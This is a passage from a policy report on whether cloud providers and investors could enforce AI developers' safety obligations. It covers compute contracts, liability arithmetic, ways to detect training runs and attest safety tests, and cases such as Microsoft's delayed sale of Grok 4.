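SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has more freedom. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5bn on SpaceXAI's computing power, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI could then stop supplying Anthropic without proving that Anthropic had broken any promise. If SpaceXAI had delivered all the planned capacity, it would lose about $3.1bn in revenue a month.

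The effect of a refusal depends on how much computing power Anthropic can buy elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5bn on short-term computing contracts, equal to about half its total bill for computing and infrastructure. It bought this capacity at short notice, and the amount was nearly twice Amazon's minimum, which averages $2.75bn a quarter. But the capacity cost much more than it would have under a long contract, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m that quarter after a profit of $974m the quarter before (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Amazon may also supply far more than the minimum in later years, and there may be less spare capacity for sale when Anthropic needs it.

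By early November, Anthropic had signed commitments totaling about $895bn, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The three minimums make up less than a third of that. Anthropic has spread its business among so many companies that no single supplier can easily stop its work, though several acting together might.

It also makes the potential gatekeepers harder to identify. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but the two sides named each other in only four. Akamai, for example, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6bn from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai.

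### Sales through the clouds

Many businesses buy Anthropic's Claude models through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 48% in the first half of 2026 but 44% over the first nine months. Given Anthropic's revenue in each period, it must have fallen to around 40% in the third quarter.

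A provider could refuse to sell a new model until the developer had finished its safety tests. This would be a narrower sanction than withdrawing computing power, because existing customers could keep using older models. The provider would lose its fees on the new model and perhaps some customers. But customers could still buy the model directly from Anthropic or through another cloud, and the refusal would not address dangers that arise inside the developer before release.

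The cloud providers also sell models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic describes its partners' overlapping roles as a conflict of interest. Google could delay a Claude model over a real safety concern and still gain customers for Gemini. Outsiders might struggle to tell which motive mattered more, so a developer has good reason not to let a competitor judge its safety tests.

### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI weakened

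Microsoft once had much more power over OpenAI than Amazon or Google has over Anthropic. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply new capacity.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring for which it had made commitments to two state attorneys general. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth around $135bn, but the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

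Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026 so that OpenAI could offer its models and products on other platforms, according to a Chinese business news report by 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models in another revision.

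Amazon completed a $50bn investment in OpenAI for about 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft's total commitment stayed at $13bn, so its percentage stake has presumably shrunk as OpenAI sold new shares to other investors.

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 14.6% at the November 2026 offering | About 27% in October 2025, probably less now |
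| Power to choose directors | None | None after the restructuring |
| Cloud purchases promised | At least $110bn | $250bn |
| Exclusive supplier of computing power | No | No, since January 2025 |
| Access to the models | Sells them through its cloud | Right to use them until 2032 |

Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models could make it a better-informed gatekeeper, because it can test a model before offering it to its own customers. But Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI by itself, because OpenAI has other suppliers. OpenAI has contracts worth about $300bn with Oracle and also buys from Amazon, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, which makes it harder to judge how easily its suppliers could leave.

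Microsoft would also lose a great deal by refusing. OpenAI provided $10bn of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In the year to June, OpenAI accounted for an estimated 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The manager of Microsoft's AI business would therefore have an even stronger reason to keep OpenAI than the company as a whole would, just as the Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit had more reason to keep Enron than Andersen did.

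### Rights to be consulted and informed

A partner without votes may still have contractual rights to hear about decisions or comment on them. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff had ordered the companies to provide information about their agreements.

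The staff found that the cloud companies had some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to limit the developers' dealings with others. They also received sensitive technical and business information that outsiders could not obtain. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, so the investor got much of the money back as revenue.

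Although the study was about competition and predates the contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, it shows that developers have accepted terms that give a partner more than a share of the profits. A right to be consulted about a release would let a partner object beforehand, but the developer could ignore the objection. Technical information about how a model runs on the partner's chips would help the partner design better chips, but would not reveal whether the developer had skipped a safety test.

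Competition regulators also give partners a reason to stay out of developers' governance. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023, but gave up the seat in July 2024 while regulators in several jurisdictions were examining the partnership. An observer could have learned about safety problems early. A rule that made partners liable for what they knew would give them another reason to decline such a seat.

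### What refusing would cost Amazon

Under the break-even rule, Amazon should refuse to supply Anthropic if its liability, multiplied by how much refusing would reduce the chance of harm, exceeds the profit it would give up. This gives a rough idea of how much liability would make Amazon refuse.

Suppose Amazon earns a 30% margin on the $110bn minimum, or $33bn. Suppose also that refusing would lower the chance of a disaster from 3% to 2%, because Anthropic could replace most of the lost capacity. Amazon would then gain financially by refusing only if its liability for a disaster exceeded $33bn divided by 0.01, or $3.3tn.

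A court could order Amazon to pay $3.3tn, about 16 times the $206bn that American tobacco companies agreed to pay over 25 years in their 1998 settlement with the states. But the threat would deter Amazon fully only if it had that much to lose. Under the same assumptions, the figure is $3.6tn for Google's contract with Anthropic and $7.5tn for Microsoft's $250bn contract with OpenAI.

The margin and the probabilities are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. The necessary liability would fall to $330bn if Amazon's refusal lowered the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, and rise to $33tn if it lowered the chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation also leaves out several of Amazon's other gains and losses.

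Amazon would lose money in a disaster even if it weren't liable. Its shares and remaining notes in Anthropic were worth about $289bn at the offering price. If a disaster made them worthless, cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point would save Amazon an expected $2.9bn. That is less than a tenth of the profit from the contract, so it would reduce the liability needed to outweigh that profit only from $3.3tn to about $3tn.

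The same stake could make Amazon more reluctant to refuse. If cutting off Anthropic lowered the value of the shares and notes by 10%, Amazon would lose another $29bn, and the necessary liability would rise to about $6tn. Some of Anthropic's lost customers might move to OpenAI, in which Amazon also has a stake, but that would offset only a small part of the loss.

Reputation probably changes the result less than one might expect. Amazon's cloud business had about $578bn of signed future sales at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum commitment was about 19% of that. At the same 30% margin, the other customers were worth about $140bn in profit. If a disaster drove away a tenth of that business, Amazon would lose $14bn in profit, so reducing the chance of disaster by one percentage point would save an expected $140m. Refusing service could also damage Amazon's reputation, since other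 large customers might worry about losing theirs.

Several providers could achieve more by refusing together. At a 30% margin, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would give up about $84bn in profit on their minimum contracts with Anthropic. If Anthropic could not replace all three, and the chance of disaster therefore fell from 3% to 0.5%, refusing would make financial sense only if they faced a combined liability of about $3.3tn. That averages $1.1tn each, a third of the liability Amazon would need to face to justify acting alone.

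The cost also depends on whether Amazon has already built the computing capacity and can rent it out again. The $33bn figure assumes that Amazon avoids the other 70% of its costs, which is realistic only if it has not yet built the data centres. Once it has bought the chips and buildings, it might save only running costs, perhaps 20% of the revenue. But if demand is strong, it can rent the capacity to another customer.

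A three-month suspension would cost Amazon less than ending the contract. If payments were spread evenly over the contract's ten years, Amazon would lose $2.75bn in revenue and save about $0.55bn in running costs.

| Amazon's decision | Profit given up | Liability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract before building the capacity | $33bn | $3.3tn |
| End it after building the capacity, which then stands idle | $88bn | $8.8tn |
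| End it and rent all the capacity to others for 3% less | $3.3bn | $330bn |
| Suspend service for three months, with the capacity idle | $2.2bn | $220bn |
| Suspend service while Anthropic still owes the minimum | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Every row assumes that the decision cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A three-month suspension would do this only if Anthropic used the time to fix the problem and could not move the work to another provider.

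The last row depends on a clause that lets Amazon suspend service after a clear safety breach while Anthropic still owes the minimum payment. Under these take-or-pay terms, refusing service would cost Amazon almost nothing, because Anthropic would bear the cost of its own breach. But Amazon could also use the clause to stop a competitor's work and still collect its money, so Anthropic would want someone independent to decide whether a breach had occurred.

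## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

A contract that let Amazon suspend service if Anthropic breached its safety obligations would help only if Amazon could detect the breach. Cloud providers know a good deal about their customers' work because they bill for the computing and maintain the machines. But they normally cannot read a customer's code or data, which hold most of the evidence about safety.

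### The four roles

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation:

1. Securing. The provider protects its data centres and networks, so that attackers cannot steal a model or shut down the services that depend on it.
2. Record keeping. It records who used its computers and how much.
3. Verifying. It checks who its customers are and whether they describe their work truthfully.
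4. Enforcing. It restricts or ends service to customers that break the rules.

Only verifying and enforcing developers' compliance with safety obligations make a cloud provider a gatekeeper. A provider can secure its own buildings regardless of what its customers do. Its records may help a regulator investigate later, but they do not stop anything by themselves.

The proposal relied mostly on information that providers already had. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and read the privacy policies of others. They found that providers commonly hold four kinds of information without looking at a customer's code or data:

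- **Identity:** names, payment details, tax numbers and the internet addresses customers connect from.
- **Billing:** the type and number of chips a customer rents, and for how long. A customer can hardly falsify this, because the provider assigns the chips.
- **Network traffic:** how much data moves between machines and in or out of the data centre, but not what the data contain.
- **Power use:** how much electricity the machines draw, which rises when the chips are busy.

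A provider that also sells a developer's models learns about the people using them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Amazon and Google can identify each customer and count the text it sends and receives. Google also has a separate tier of abuse monitoring for some powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. But this oversight mainly checks the models' users rather than their developer.

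### Telling training from inference

Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference runs the model to produce answers. A provider would need to tell training from inference to check a promise such as Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model.

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results and start again, often about once a second. Power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference is less regular because customers send requests at different times. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to stand out because of the number of chips, their steady heavy use, the traffic between them and the lack of traffic to the internet.

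When they wrote, the best classifiers were about 95% accurate on research data. They warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator. Later studies did better:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine routine readings from each chip, once a second | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work |
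| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip, over five seconds | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power use of a whole data centre, over five minutes | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

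A chip's own readings are the easiest to collect, but whoever controls the software can falsify them. An outside power meter avoids this problem. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their method also detects a regular rhythm, which some other kinds of computing share. All three studies found that disguising training made it harder to detect, but usually also slower or more expensive.

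Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. If a provider used it on 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 were undeclared training runs, it would flag about 20 training runs and 30 other jobs. A flag would be a good reason to question the customer, but not to cut off its access.

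### Counting the operations

Some AI laws apply only above a certain amount of computing, measured in operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A provider can estimate the total with a simple formula:

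**Operations = chips × maximum operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the work actually achieves. Heim and colleagues calculated that 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their result implies a maximum speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

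**60,000 × (6.3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 10²⁶**

The provider knows from its bills how many chips were used and for how long, and from the manufacturer how fast the chips can run. It has to measure or estimate utilisation. At 17% utilisation, the total would be only half the California threshold.

The formula gives an upper limit on the number of operations used for training. If the customer ran inference on half of the chips, it would have used only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for training. The provider therefore has to distinguish training from inference as well as count operations.

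It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack contains 72 chips and performs 2.5 × 10¹⁸ training operations per second, according to Hashrate Index (2026). At the same utilisation, about 15 racks (roughly 1,100 chips, instead of 60,000) would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic, so the operations are not fully comparable. But if the threshold stays the same, providers will have to check many more customers than Heim and colleagues expected.

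A provider's count would still be a useful check on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. The count would be most useful for finding a large developer that regulators did not know about. It would reveal little about Anthropic or OpenAI, which regulators already know are large.

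The thresholds also leave out inference. *Beyond Training* points out that a developer can make a model more capable without further training, by letting it compute longer before it answers.

### What the provider's records leave out

In a safety test, the developer gives the model questions or tasks and records what it does. This is a kind of inference, so it looks much like serving customers to a provider that sees only power use and traffic.

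A developer might promise to spend two weeks testing whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The provider may see that 500 chips ran inference during those weeks, but it cannot see which model they ran, what the questions were, how the model answered or whether the developer changed its plans as a result. The provider's records could disprove the developer's claim that it ran the test if all its chips were idle at the time, but a large developer's chips are rarely all idle.

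A cloud provider that sells a developer's model can test the model's public safeguards, as any customer can, but it cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally or tell whether the developer ignored a warning from its own staff.

Giving the provider access to the developer's code and data would solve some of this, but Heim and colleagues considered it unacceptable. Providers promise not to look at customers' data except in limited cases, such as when the law requires it. Anthropic would also be reluctant to show its unreleased models to competitors such as Google and Amazon.

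### Proving a test without revealing the model

Confidential computing could let a developer prove facts about its work without showing the provider everything. The hardware keeps code and data encrypted so the machine's operator cannot read them. It also produces an attestation, a signed report identifying the software the machine loaded. An outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's records, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

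*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. In outline, such a test could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program.
2. The developer loads the model and the program into the protected part of the machine.
3. The machine runs the test and signs a report that identifies the model, the program and the score.
4. The auditor checks the report without seeing the model's weights.

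This would prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, not that the test was good or that the developer later released the same model. Unless it had to report every attempt, a developer could also run the test several times and submit only the best result. Everyone involved would also have to trust the chip maker.

Confidential computing on AI chips was still limited in 2025. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft and Google offered confidential H100 chips for production use, and the direct links between those chips were not encrypted. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encrypted links, but no cloud provider yet offered its B100 chips with confidential computing.

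CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced confidential computing for a whole Vera Rubin rack in January 2026, with availability through partners in the second half of the year. Nvidia describes the rack as the first protected environment of that size. But the abstract of a June talk at the CC Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of chips as one system. A large training run also needs many racks.

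A safety test needs far fewer chips than training does, so attested tests will probably be practical before attested training. *Beyond Training* expects attested inference to need roughly two to three more years of work. It found that the parts already existed, but none of the main services for using models offered them to customers.

Security is also a problem when the operator is under suspicion. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine could extract secrets from environments of this kind. The company that owns the machines has that access, even if guards keep outsiders away.

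### Which obligations a provider could check

The table compares what a provider can learn from its usage records with what attestation might add. The obligations come from the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and developers' published promises.

| Safety obligation | From usage records | What attestation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a regulator that a model has passed a computing threshold | Detectable, if one provider hosts all the training | A signed total |
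| Delay a large training run | Partly detectable: the provider can see large-scale training, but not which model it is for | Proof of which model the developer is training |
| Protect model weights from theft | Partly detectable: the provider sees attacks on its own network, but not how the developer's staff handle the weights | Proof that the provider's machines kept the weights encrypted |
| Hold back a model from release | Partly detectable: the provider knows which models it sells, but not what the developer runs for others | Proof of which model is serving customers |
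| Report serious safety incidents | Partly detectable: the provider may notice an attack on its data centre, but not harmful behaviour by a model | Very little |
| Test a model before release | Not detectable | Proof that an agreed test ran |
| Report test results truthfully | Not detectable | Proof of the score |
| Use safeguards that work | Not detectable, though a provider that sells the model can test it | Proof that a safeguard was running, but not that it worked |

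A cloud provider can best detect breaches of obligations about how much computing a developer uses. Obligations to test a model and report the results honestly are closer to the purpose of the safety rules, but to check these the provider would depend on evidence from the developer.

### Work spread across several providers

No single provider sees all of Anthropic's work, because Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. If a developer trained one model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three providers, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the California threshold, but each provider would see less than half the threshold amount.

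A developer could also split its work among providers to avoid a rule, much as money launderers split large payments. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult for the most advanced models, because each new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set slightly above the computing used for existing models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers to stay below it. Faster chips and better methods of training across separate sites have since weakened that argument.

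Egan and Heim (2023) suggested in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers could compare records to detect customers who split their computing between providers. Without such sharing, detection is likely to be hard, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). But competing providers that share customer information could break competition law, so a regulator might have to collect the records and add up each customer's total itself.

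A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it. Google's cloud staff could count the operations that went into Gemini, but they work for the company they would be checking. Heim and colleagues suggested inspections and whistleblower protection for such cases. A power meter could also help, since a regulator could attach it to the building's supply without relying on the company's software.

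Heim and colleagues had a similar worry about providers that own part of a developer. Both companies gain when the developer moves faster, so they have an unusually strong reason to agree on a false report. Amazon and Google, for example, own large stakes in Anthropic.

### Stopping one danger without stopping everything

Cloud providers routinely suspend customers' accounts, and they can still do so when a customer uses confidential computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing system, notes that whoever controls the host machine can deny service at any time, even if they cannot read the data on it.

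Stopping only the dangerous part of a customer's work is harder. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that does not know which chips run which model may have to shut down all the customer's chips.

Suddenly cutting off a widely used model could do a lot of damage. Heim and colleagues warned that an attack on such a model could shut down dozens of critical services across a country, and a cutoff by the cloud provider would cause much the same disruption. It would harm hospitals or banks that had done nothing wrong. The provider would therefore hesitate to act without strong evidence.

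Stopping a training run harms fewer outsiders, because nobody yet depends on the unfinished model. It also happens before release, when a safety breach may be easier to correct. But it does nothing about a dangerous model already in use. Heim and colleagues also listed milder steps, such as slowing a customer's access, reducing its computing power or stopping a single job.

A contract could make these steps easier to use. The developer could agree to train new models and serve existing ones on separate groups of machines, and to tell the provider which group is which. The provider could then suspend the training machines and leave the public service running. It would still need to check that the developer had not moved training to the other machines, and a classifier might be accurate enough for that.

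### Constitutional objections to compelled monitoring

Laws that force providers to monitor customers may conflict with the US Constitution. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) accepts that the government can probably require providers to report objective figures, such as the computing power used or the length of a training run. Lu objects to rules that would make providers decrypt customers' data or judge how dangerous a model is.

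One objection rests on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud provider is a private company, but a court may treat it as the government's agent if it has no reason of its own to monitor a customer's data. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. Lu argues that this rule may cover usage figures but not encrypted content, because a customer that encrypts its data has tried to keep it private. Agreeing to a provider's terms of service would count as consent to a search only if the terms were clear and specific enough.

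The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu argues that computer code can be expression, so an order to write a decryption tool is probably compelled speech. Requiring a provider to give its opinion of a model could raise a similar problem. The customer-identification rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 came close to requiring such opinions, because providers would have had to report certain models that could help with cyberattacks, and the draft did not explain how to decide which models could.

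Heim and colleagues' proposal avoids much of this conflict because it relies mainly on figures that providers already collect for their own billing and maintenance. Attestation could make decryption unnecessary, because the developer would prove a fact about its work without handing over the contents. A developer and a provider could also agree on monitoring in a contract. The Constitution restricts the government, not private agreements, although this argument is weaker if a law requires the contract term.

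These replies work less well for a duty to judge whether a developer's safety tests are adequate, because that judgement is an opinion, not a usage figure. A regulator could make the judgement and order the provider to act on it, so the provider would not have to inspect the model or publish a view about it.

Heim and colleagues warn that requiring American providers to report on European customers could conflict with EU privacy law. The EU's highest court has already struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The privacy risk is greater for inference than for training, because records of individual requests can reveal what people asked a model.

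## What have investors and cloud partners done when safety was at stake?

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to an Israeli military unit. It did so without reading the unit's data. The unit was not an AI developer, but the case shows that a provider can enforce its terms of use against a powerful customer. Partners and investors of AI developers have faced comparable choices since at least 2022. Some of these choices became public only months or years later, through lawsuits and letters that journalists obtained.

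| Date | Who had to decide | Support at stake | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft | A place for OpenAI's GPT-4 in the Bing search engine | Reportedly tested the model in India without the approval of a joint safety board |
| November 2023 | Microsoft | Money, computing power and jobs for OpenAI's staff | Offered to hire the staff after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive |
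| July to September 2025 | Microsoft | A place for xAI's Grok 4 on its cloud | Delayed general sale, then sold the model with a warning |
| August to September 2025 | Microsoft | Storage and AI services for the Israeli unit | Disabled some of them |
| January 2026 | Apple | A place for Grok in the App Store | Rejected updates and privately threatened removal |
| January 2026 | xAI's investors | New money | Completed a $20bn funding round |
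| March 2026 | Anthropic's investors and cloud partners | Cloud sales, investment and political support | Kept selling Claude outside defence work, and mostly backed the company |

### A provider that enforced its terms of use

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of civilians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms ban mass surveillance of civilians, and the company announced a review nine days later. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff in a 25 September email, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had examined only its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's account, showing that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.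 Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions.

The unit's next steps are less certain because the evidence comes from anonymous sources. A later Guardian article, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, and neither the military nor Amazon commented. If the sources were right, Microsoft ended its own involvement without stopping the surveillance. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft also continued to supply the ministry with other products.

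Microsoft had a clear rule to apply, and it could switch off particular subscriptions without cutting off the whole ministry. It also relied on The Guardian, whose sources, Smith acknowledged, had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider that wanted to act on a skipped safety test would probably need a similar tip, perhaps from one of the developer's employees. It would also need a contract that defined a breach, and "adequate testing" is harder to define than mass surveillance.

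### A joint safety board, and a test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. According to Microsoft's October 2023 account of its safety policies, the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Reviewers assessed the model's capabilities, among other things. By then, the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

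On paper, this gave Microsoft early information, agreed triggers and a chance to object, which is much of what a gatekeeper needs. But Microsoft also wanted to use the models in its own products.

Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint board, according to a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 and summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft itself has described the board, but the claim that it bypassed the board depends on the magazine's reporting.

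If the report is accurate, OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft. OpenAI was also in a weak position to insist on caution, because Microsoft was then its exclusive cloud provider and largest investor. A joint board could restrain Microsoft only if Microsoft respected its decisions or OpenAI was willing to withhold the model.

Microsoft described the board in 2023, before the companies loosened their partnership, so the board may no longer operate. Its past decisions may still matter in court, since one lawsuit alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

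### How Microsoft responded when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning signs that led the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees had also complained about how he managed the company.

The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave the public no details. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that conversations with board members had not made their reasons clear either, according to Courthouse News. Nadella worried that many employees would leave, and tried to reassure customers that their services would continue.

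Microsoft had invested $1bn in OpenAI in 2019, $2bn in 2021 and $10bn in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and its own products depended on OpenAI's models. But it had no seat on the board and could not overrule the dismissal.

Within 24 hours, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reported from Nadella's testimony. Microsoft then announced it would offer jobs to all OpenAI employees. Altman was back in charge a few days later, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft executives also exchanged messages with Altman about possible members of a new board, and GeekWire reported that their names became public during the testimony.

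Microsoft influenced the outcome by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees, and did not need to withhold anything from OpenAI. If the employees had accepted, the board would have kept its formal authority over a company with hardly any staff. Their loyalty to Altman also mattered, so Microsoft's offer may not have been decisive.

How far safety was at stake is also disputed. In its March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, OpenAI said that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence about the India test, although the test could have damaged the board's trust in Altman without being a safety concern in the reviewers' sense. Microsoft could reasonably have thought it was rescuing an important supplier from an unexplained decision.

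But the episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes a strategic partner will strengthen a developer's internal oversight. Microsoft could have made its help conditional on an explanation or an independent inquiry, which would have protected the board's role while the facts were established. The testimony describes efforts to keep the team together and stop its leaders from going to a competitor. The testimony became public because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company. The judge dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported.

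### Microsoft sells a model it considers less safe

By the summer of 2025, Microsoft was also preparing to sell models from xAI, Musk's AI company. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, days after its Grok chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X.

Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on Azure as soon as OpenAI releases them, but it did not do this with xAI's Grok 4. According to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, an August 2025 report in The Verge, Microsoft staff spent July attacking the model to find weaknesses. An anonymous source described some of the early results as "very ugly". Dataconomy (2025), summarising the report, wrote that Microsoft was preparing a private preview instead of offering the model to all its customers.

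Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale on 29 September, 82 days after its release. Microsoft wrote in the launch announcement that it had worked with xAI on safety over the previous month and turned on its own content filter by default. In its model card, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft warned that the model was "less aligned" than the others it had tested and sold directly, more likely to produce harmful content, and worse on tests of whether users could get around its safeguards. Microsoft also told customers to run their own evaluations before using the model in a working product.

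The delay and the warning are both documented, but only anonymous sources link the delay directly to the test results. Microsoft tested the model, held it back for a time and published findings that might deter customers, which is more than a reseller interested only in sales would have done. By contrast, auditors under the old system in Gujarat reported that the plants paying them were cleaner than they really were.

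Still, Microsoft sold a model it had found to be less safe. It decided that customers could manage the remaining risk with a filter and a warning. This may be reasonable for a company using Grok to analyse documents, but it doesn't protect people from others who use the model to harm them. Microsoft also had limited power over xAI, which trained Grok on its own supercomputer, Colossus, and offered it to the public through X. Refusing to sell Grok 4 would have protected Azure's customers but left the public service running.

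### Grok's images, and a threat nobody heard about

That public service caused another scandal in early January 2026 because X users were using Grok to create sexualised images of real women without their consent, and in some cases of minors.

On 6 January, xAI announced that it had raised $20bn. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) listed Nvidia, Valor Equity Partners, the Qatar Investment Authority and Fidelity among the investors. The round exceeded its original $15bn target, according to Gizmodo. The next day, *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) pointed out that xAI was raising billions without having solved the problem with Grok.

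The deal had been in the works for months, so the timing may be less damning than it looks. Some investors may have made binding commitments before the images spread. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how many investors could still have refused on 6 January. An investor that wanted to keep this option would need a clause letting it withdraw if a serious safety problem emerged before it paid.

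The Atlantic asked several of xAI's largest investors about Grok's deepfake images, and they did not answer, according to *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem*, a short item in The Verge. Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle and AMD, which supplied xAI with various kinds of infrastructure, also kept quiet.

Apple had in fact been putting pressure on xAI in private. On 30 January, it described its actions in a letter to three senators who had urged it to remove Grok and X from its App Store. NBC News obtained the letter, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) covered it in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* sets out what happened:

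1. Apple found that both apps broke its rules on offensive content, and asked xAI and X for plans to improve their moderation.
2. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It accepted that X had largely fixed its violations, but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app.
4. After further discussions, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

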